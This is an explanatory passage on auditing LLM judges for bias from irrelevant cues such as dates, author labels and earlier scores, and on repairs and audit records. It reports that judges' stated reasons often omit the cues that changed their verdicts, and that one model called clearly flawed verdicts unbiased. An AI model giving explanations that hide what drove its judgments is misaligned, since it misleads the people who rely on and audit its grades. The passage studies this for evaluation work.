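*The Judge Who Never Admits* measured how labels affected verdicts and whether the judges' reasons mentioned them. It used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' explanations of factual topics, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The prompt ended with a sentence about each answer, such as one dating the first to 2025 and one dating the second to 1950. The researchers swapped the labels and ran each pair again. They tried six kinds of label: the answer's supposed source, its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

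Six judges picked the better answer in each pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers counted how often the judges mentioned the label in their reasons, and called this the cue acknowledgement rate. In this selection of results, the shift is the change in how often a judge picked the first answer when the researchers swapped the labels. A positive shift means the judge favoured the answer labelled recent, educated or written by a Black author.

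| Judge | Items | Label | Shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | +71 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Education | +65 | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | Date | +30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | Date | +37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Date | +32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | ELI5 | Ethnicity | −3 | 46% |

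Claude 3 Haiku's choice between two stories depended heavily on which one had the recent date, but none of the 200 reasons it gave mentioned a date. Such omissions were typical for the stories. At least 12 of the 36 combinations of judge and label produced a shift of 20 points or more on LitBench, and only one of those had more than 7% of reasons mentioning the label.

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates when explaining their verdicts on factual questions, and their verdicts still shifted slightly more than GPT-4o's. An auditor who read these explanations would have been right to suspect the dates, but would also have suspected the ethnicity labels, which barely changed the overall results.

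The design made omissions likely. The prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, and a language model writes its output in order, so the reason came too late to affect the choice. The prompt also asked why the chosen answer was better, which encourages the judge to list that answer's merits. A judge that reasons before giving a verdict might reveal more. However, Gupta and colleagues found no mention of their notices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, although their search lacked a positive control.

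A mention doesn't always indicate a fault, either. The ELI5 prompt included an instruction to consider correctness, and an explanation from 1950 could well be out of date. Gemma and Qwen may have been interpreting that instruction reasonably, though this would not justify the shifts on stories.

### What the shift figures measure

*The Judge Who Never Admits* defines its shift as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap, which is a flip rate. Its tables instead report a difference in selection rates, which is a net shift. *The Silent Judge*, an earlier version of the study with two judges, gives the underlying figures for GPT-4o and the date labels on ELI5:

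```
First answer 2025, second 1950:   picks the first in 72 of 100 pairs
First answer 1950, second 2025:   picks the first in 42 of 100 pairs

net shift   =  72 − 42  =  30 points
flip rate   =  anywhere from 30% to 86%
```

The flip rate would be 30% if every change favoured the newer label, and 86% if GPT-4o picked the first answer both times in only 14 pairs, the fewest these totals allow.

This matters most for the smallest figures. Gemma's shift of 0 for ethnicity could result from changes in opposite directions that cancelled out, and the paper doesn't report a rerun rate, which would help to interpret it. With only 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could also be due to chance.

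All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, but newer judges still react to irrelevant context. Lukassen and colleagues found that, averaged over twelve tests, the median LLM judge of 2026 changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. Those figures don't measure whether newer judges mention the cues more often.

### Asking the judge whether it was biased

An auditor could also ask the grader directly about bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), using 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. In each pair, another model had added invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. Claude chose the wrong answer in 106 pairs. When asked to check those verdicts for bias towards authority, it corrected only 28.

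In the typical failure, Claude recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still described the verdict as unbiased. Attributing the verdict to a different model made almost no difference, so Claude doesn't seem to have done this because the verdict was its own. Naming the bias in the prompt helped, but asking only about "any systematic bias" raised the number of correct verdicts by just 10. An auditor looking for unknown cues could only ask the general question.

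Some of the 106 verdicts may really have been unbiased, because Claude might have made the same mistakes without the added citations. Yin and colleagues report no results for the same pairs without them. Warning Claude about citations before it gave its verdict corrected 62 of the mistakes, which suggests that the citations caused many of them. But it would take a paired test to tell whether Claude's self-assessment was wrong in a particular case.

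### Finding a direction inside the model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases, that correlates with some property of the text. They can then add this pattern to the activations while the model is running and see what changes.

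Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for directions that go with biased grades. They worked in six steps:

1. They collected answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and altered each one in 14 ways. There were seven kinds of cue, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a note that 96% or only 19% of earlier reviewers had rated the answer highly.
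2. Judges scored every version from 1 to 10. For three open models, the researchers also recorded the activations just before the score.
3. They kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least 2 points in the expected direction.
4. For each kind of cue, they subtracted the activations for the unaltered answer from those for the altered one and summarised the differences as a single direction. As a check, they also fitted a boundary between the unaltered answers and the most displaced altered ones.
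5. They added the direction to the activations for unaltered answers, to see whether scores would move as if the cue were there. They also subtracted it from the activations for altered answers, to see whether the scores would recover.
6. They repeated the addition with random directions of the same length.

The note about unimpressed reviewers lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score by 1.56 points, but the note about impressed reviewers also lowered it, by 0.46. Part of the first effect may therefore come from adding any such note, whatever it says.

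The prompts printed in the paper also ask for a rating without giving any criteria, and they include a place for the answer but not for the question. If the judges worked from exactly these prompts, they had little information besides the answer and the notes, so the notes may have influenced the ratings more than they would in ordinary grading. Human annotators rated the answers about equal in quality with and without the notes.

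The next table shows how far Llama-3.1-8B's scores moved for four unfavourable cues. Each figure is the average number of points that scores would have to change to turn one set into the other.

| Unfavourable cue | Cue in the text | Its direction added | Another cue's direction added | Random direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few reviewers liked the answer | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author is an extremist | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
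| The claims lack citations | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| The answer is unreviewed AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The random directions moved scores far less, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the effect. This is good evidence that the directions Xu and colleagues found can control the score, but weaker evidence that the cues normally work through them. The added direction moved scores about twice as far as the cue did, because the researchers tuned its strength to produce the largest shift that kept the output usable. They acknowledge that they found one sufficient way to move the scores, which may not be the one the model normally uses.

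Subtracting the direction from altered answers closed 52% to 62% of the gap to the original scores for the three cues tested. On answers not used to fit the direction, it closed 45% to 54%.

### What selecting the affected answers does

These results apply only to answers that passed the filter in step 3. Xu and colleagues argue that if a cue doesn't move the score, there is no grading failure to explain. That makes sense for studying what happens inside the model when a score falls sharply. But unfavourable cues lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score by only about 0.85 points, so most altered answers probably didn't pass the filter. Subtracting the direction from an answer whose score never fell might push the score above its fair level. Holding out some answers when fitting the direction doesn't solve this, because those answers had passed the same filter.

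The filter also makes it harder to tell what the direction represents. In every pair with an unfavourable cue, the altered answer both contained the cue and scored at least 2 points lower than the original. A direction fitted to such pairs could partly represent low scores in general, whatever their cause. The column for other cues' directions is consistent with this, since in three of the four cases a direction fitted to the wrong cue moved the scores nearly as far as the right cue's text did. Xu and colleagues interpret the overlap as a region that different biases share, but a general low-score component would produce the same pattern.

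A positive control could distinguish between these explanations. The researchers could fit another direction to answers that lost 2 points because of an inserted factual error. If subtracting that direction also restored the scores of answers with a bad review attached, the original direction would not be specific to bias.

The activation method also requires the paired test that the auditor hoped to skip, because the auditor has to score each answer with and without the cue to find the ones that pass the filter.

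### Predicting which scores will fall

The most useful result for an auditor comes from a simple classifier that Xu and colleagues trained to estimate, from the activations for a single altered answer, whether the cue had lowered its score by at least 1 point. For this part of the work, they kept answers whose scores had stayed the same. They measured the classifier with AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen affected answer above a randomly chosen unaffected one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

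On three benchmarks not used in training, the AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.62 for GPT-4o-mini, which estimated the same thing from the text of the answers. When a different three benchmarks were held out, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.83. A more complex classifier reached 0.90 on benchmarks used in training but only 0.75 on the held-out ones.

The classifier was tested on new questions, but with the same seven kinds of cue it was trained on. A note about unimpressed reviewers lowered scores by 1.56 points on average, while an unpleasant emotional tone lowered them by only 0.07, so the classifier could do fairly well just by recognising which cue was present. GPT-4o-mini had no training examples to learn these differences from. A better comparison would be a classifier trained on the text of the same altered answers, and a better test would leave one kind of cue out of training and test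 on it.

Activations were much better at revealing whether an answer contained an unfavourable cue at all (AUC 0.97, compared with 0.82). Finding an author label in a grader's activations therefore doesn't show that the label changed the score.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) separates three claims: that information can be read from a model's activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the model used the information to reach its original verdict. The paper's experiments support the first two claims but do not settle the third.

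One study tested 50 open judges on pairs in which the superficially better answer was the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of the classifier's agreement came from length, since always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the classifier still scored 68.6%, so the activations contained information about quality that the verdicts often did not reflect.

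Switching off parts of a model can locate some biases. Switching off a small set of each model's attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another, reduced the effect of answer order by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. A popular shortcut estimates each component's influence without switching anything off, but its estimates had a correlation of only 0.31 with the measured effects, so an auditor who relied on it would often blame the wrong component.

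### How to use them alongside a paired test

The reasons graders give are a good source of cues to test. The auditor can read a few hundred from ordinary runs and list everything in them that the grading rule doesn't cover. Some of these cues will be harmless, and others will show that the rule is ambiguous, as the dates on factual answers did. A label should stay on the list even if it never appears in the reasons.

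A paired test can also show whether a grader's stated reasons are worth monitoring in daily use. Suppose swapping a label changes 60 of 400 verdicts, and the reasons mention the label in half of those 60. If they also mention it in half of the other 340, the mentions don't help to find the affected verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* reports only overall rates, so its results can't show whether mentions would help, even for Gemma and Qwen.

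Activations are more useful for deciding which answers to retest. Suppose a cue lowers the scores of 5% of 10,000 answers, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.82 flags one in ten of the unaffected ones. If its estimates for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, it will catch about half of the affected answers:

```
affected answers flagged      =    500 × 50%   =    250
unaffected answers flagged    =  9,500 × 10%   =    950

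answers to retest             =  1,200
random answers to retest to find the same 250  =  5,000
```

That saves a useful amount of work for a service that wants to correct individual grades. Estimating the average effect still requires a random sample, because the classifier flags answers whose grades are likely to have changed.

Auditors also cannot read the activations of most commercial graders, because they lack access to the models' internals. The direction for a given cue also differs between models. After Xu and colleagues aligned the activations of three models, the directions for the same cue had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 means identical and unrelated directions are close to 0. An auditor therefore has to fit a new direction for each new grader, using examples from a paired test of that grader.

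## Reducing leakage and checking the repair

When a paired test finds leakage, a developer can take the irrelevant material out of the prompt, arrange the prompts so that its effects cancel, or tell the grader to ignore it. It makes sense to try these repairs in that order. Removing the material turns the prompt back into the control prompt, so it works however the grader would have reacted. Balancing works only if the effect is about the same size in each arrangement, and an instruction works only if the model follows it. (Reward models can also be retrained, with the mixed results described earlier.)

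### Removing the material

Author labels are easy to remove, and removing them can clearly change the scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten judges rate sets of 20 story ingredients that language models had picked from a list of 200. The ingredients were prewritten sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had picked them. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own sets, after the analysis adjusted for the quality of each model's picks and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets. The researchers then labelled each set, sometimes falsely, as the judge's own or another model's. On a scale from 1 to 7, sets labelled "own" averaged 4.9 and those labelled "other" averaged 4.5, regardless of which model had picked them.

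Masking is less complete for ordinary text because a judge may recognise an author's style. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a system that locks in the scores before anyone reveals the authors' names. This proves that the scores came first, but it can't stop a judge from guessing who wrote the text.

Some cues in the answers can also be removed. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five judges preferred markdown formatting to plain prose with the same content 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. If the grading rule doesn't cover formatting, a program can strip it from every answer, except where the layout carries meaning, as in code.

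The prompt should not include earlier scores when the rule requires an independent opinion. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this the direct safeguard. Regrading should also happen in a fresh call, because a continued conversation still contains the old verdict.

Grading each item in a fresh call matters even when no item has an earlier score. Developers often put many items in one prompt to save money, and each item then becomes context for the others. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five small open models grade the same 2,000 items in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers, at least 6.5 percentage points more than trivial changes such as rewording the instructions did. One model marked a student's answer correct when grading it alone, but only partly correct in two of three batches.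 Accuracy barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15% of decisions. On star ratings of reviews, an easier task, the five small models changed less than 4%.

Xie and Alanwar recommend grading each ambiguous item in its own prompt. Storing the processed instructions and reusing them for each item can avoid most of the extra computation.

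Grading each criterion in a separate call can also help. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging several criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of 12 essay graders, separate calls halved the tendency of one overall impression to influence every sub-score.

For an input guardrail, the simplest repair is to send it the user's request without the retrieved documents. If the documents need checking as well, they can go in a separate call.

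### Balancing what has to stay

A pairwise judge has to read one answer first, so the developer can't remove the effect of order, but can run both orders and average the scores. Suppose answer A deserves 7.0, answer B deserves 7.4, and the judge adds 0.6 to whichever comes first:

| Order | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 7.6 | 7.4 | A |
| B first | 7.0 | 8.0 | B |
| Average | 7.3 | 7.7 | B |

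The bonus now raises both scores by 0.3, so B wins by the correct margin of 0.4.

If the judge names only a winner, a common rule is to keep the verdict if both orders give the same winner and otherwise call a tie. Here, that rule would give a tie although B is better. When *Judging the Judges* tested the rule on MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people rose by 4.7 points, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On a benchmark such as LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, every tie counts as an error.

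Balancing the order doubles the price, and whether it is worth that depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) ran pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the second both times on 68 pairs and the first both times on 38. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) balanced the order of the score levels in a rubric. This brought scores detectably closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias, and never moved them detectably further away.

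Balancing works less well for batches. When Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine orders and took a majority vote, 52% to 60% of the flips remained. Reordering a batch can't cancel the effect of which items are in it. Averaging is also less effective for decisions than for scores. If context causes only a little of the variation in scores, averaging over nine unrelated contexts cuts the variance it adds to a ninth, but the flips only to about a third.

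Averaging also fails for material that has no natural opposite. For example, averaging the results for a low and a high earlier score won't help if any earlier score makes the grader stricter.

### Asking the grader to ignore it

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt. One required GPT-4.1 to analyse the answer step by step before scoring it. The other told it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision labels. They tried both on a single summary, with 100 calls without metadata and 400 with a failing earlier score:

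| Prompt | Average without metadata | Average with metadata | Shift (95% interval) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 (−0.46 to −0.40) | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 (−0.70 to −0.57) | 17.7% |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 (−0.48 to −0.44) | 6.2% |

Adding a warning did not reduce the shift, and adding step-by-step reasoning made it about 48% larger. With the warning, the grader's score no longer depended on the value of the earlier score, but it was still lower when the metadata was present.

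The warning raised the average score with metadata from 3.82 to 4.04, back above the pass mark of 4, but it raised the average without metadata by slightly more. A developer who compared only the prompts with metadata would have missed this and thought that the warning worked. These intervals cover only repeated calls on one summary, so other texts could give different results.

The warning did better on the company's 441 marketing messages, where the earlier label in the metadata was always wrong. Adding up the published results for the messages that the older classifier had got right and wrong gives these totals:

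| Prompt | Correct without metadata | Correct with metadata | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 215 | 175 | −40 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 231 | 187 | −44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | −16 |

Of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, GPT-4.1 with the warning labelled 163 correctly whether or not the metadata was included. The 16 correct labels lost when the metadata was included were all on messages that the classifier had got wrong. Step-by-step reasoning improved overall accuracy but did not protect against the metadata.

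Removing the metadata gave 215 correct labels, about as many as adding the warning instead (213). Doing both gave 229.

She et al. found similarly mixed results when they tried to keep Wikipedia passages from affecting guardrails. Setting GPT-oss-120B to high reasoning effort lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. A smaller share of the input flips went from right to wrong, but the model still missed more harmful requests with the passages than without them. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases.

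They also rewrote the prompts to say that the message might contain retrieved documents, which the guardrail should ignore. This lowered the flip rate for three of five input guardrails and all five output guardrails. However, for four of the input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong. That can leave the guardrail worse off, as these invented figures for harmful requests show:

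```
before:  100 flips, 70% from right to wrong   =  70 − 30  =  40 more missed
after:    80 flips, 85% from right to wrong   =  68 − 12  =  56 more missed
```

An instruction takes little effort to add, so it's worth trying, but these results don't justify relying on one without testing it on the particular grader and task.

### When a panel of judges helps

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote, and can cancel biases that point in opposite directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges partly for this reason. Llama 3 70B favoured the first answer, Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second by a similar margin, and Command R Plus was little affected by most other cues. This panel was less biased than a panel of all the larger models or all the smaller ones, but apologies and answer order still affected it. This is as expected, because all three members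 slightly favoured apologies, and Command R Plus also favoured the first answer, by 13 points. They also picked the members using results from the same items, which probably overstates how well the panel works.

The panel agreed with human annotators on 70% of pairs, compared with 71% for its best member. The panel of smaller models also reached 70%, although none of its members exceeded 69%. A panel can therefore be useful when no single judge is clearly better than the others.

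Extra judges add little if they make the same mistakes. The formula for repeated calls applies here too, with judges in place of runs:

```
effective number of judges  =  n / ( 1 + (n − 1) × ρ )

n = judges     ρ = average correlation between two judges' errors

nine judges, ρ = 0.39     9 / ( 1 + 8 × 0.39 )  =  2.2
three judges, ρ = 0.56    3 / ( 1 + 2 × 0.56 )  =  1.4
```

The nine judges in Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, were made by seven companies and classified how pairs of sentences were related. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. On a second dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, though a developer needs human labels to identify the best judge. Ambiguous items don't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were equivalent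 to only 2.7 independent judges even on items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors overlapped heavily, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was right only 91.5% of the time. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better than the three frontier judges (71.3% against 68.0%). Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors and choose the voting method.

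Leakage can bias a panel's verdict even if its members' other errors are independent, because a cue may push all their scores in the same direction. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' main experiment, averaging the scores of all eight models would still have left a fall of 0.25 points. A developer should therefore run the paired test on the panel's combined verdict. As a fallback for factual claims, *JuryProbe* (2026) suggests checking risky approvals against evidence instead of trusting the panel's agreement.

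### Checking the repair

The results for the warning show why the check needs both the original and the repaired prompt, each with and without the cue. The check should use new wordings of the cue, because a warning that mentions "prior scores" may not work on "A reviewer gave this 4 out of 10". It should also use new answers, because a developer who has tried several warnings on the same answers may have picked one that did best by chance. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) similarly recommends measuring any tuned judge setup again on data left out of the tuning.

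The pass mark and the limits from the first audit should stay the same. If the repair makes the grader more lenient overall, the developer may need to adjust the pass mark using human labels, but then has to repeat the check.

Suppose the tutoring service has to keep earlier scores in its prompt and adds a warning. These are invented results, with 90% intervals for the first two changes:

| Check | Original prompt | With the warning | Requirement |
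|---|---|---|---|
| Change in pass rate caused by a low earlier score (2,000 answers) | −4.0 points | −0.5 points (−1.6 to +0.6) | Whole interval above −2 |
| Agreement with human markers (1,000 answers) | 86% | 85% (change of −2.5 to +0.5 points) | Fall of less than 3 points |
| Good answers that fail after someone inserts a serious error | 90% | 64% | At least 85% |

The warning has reduced leakage to an acceptable level, but the service should still reject it because the grader now passes many answers with serious errors. Agreement with human markers has hardly changed, possibly because ordinary answers contain too few such errors to affect it.

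If the grading rule makes some context relevant, the check should also include items that test whether the grader uses it. For example, a grader told to ignore all metadata might ignore an answer's date even when the rule is to judge whether the answer was true when written. As with reward models, the developer should also rerun the tests for other cues.

### The audit record

The published record should let another team repeat the audit and see everything the first team tried:

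| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Grader | Exact model version, dates of use, sampling settings, output format and parsing rules |
| Prompts | Full text of every version, including the grading rule, cues and placebo text |
| Items | Source, number, share of borderline items, and how well human markers agreed |
| Cues tried | Every cue and wording, including those from pilot runs |
| Effect sizes | Net shift, flip rate, rerun rate and change in acceptance, with intervals, for each cue and type of answer |
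| Failed tests | Cues with no clear effect, undecided results, failed positive controls, parsing failures and repairs that didn't work |
| New audit | The events that make these results out of date |

*LLJ Cards* (2026) has a template for the first two entries. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* adds the rules for ties and abstentions and, for panels, the correlation between the judges' errors. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* recommends reporting how many scores cross each of several possible pass marks, which helps readers who use a different one.

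Sunkavalli's audit is a good model for reporting failed tests. It lists every preregistered hypothesis with its outcome, including two that the data did not support, and describes a further check that overturned one of its comparisons. The public files include the raw output of all 110,571 calls, but not the text of the English essays, because the rules of the source competition forbid redistributing it.

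The same audit shows why a record needs an expiry condition. All five model changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average essay score, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. One provider also withdrew a model partway through the study. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

A service can regrade a fixed set like this every week, in case the provider changes the model without changing its name. The set should include copies with the main cues, because an author label could affect a new version's scores differently even if the average score stays the same. The service should run a new audit if scores shift clearly on the copies with or without cues. It should also run one after a new model version, any edit to the prompt, grading rule or parser, or the addition of a new metadata field or type of answer.
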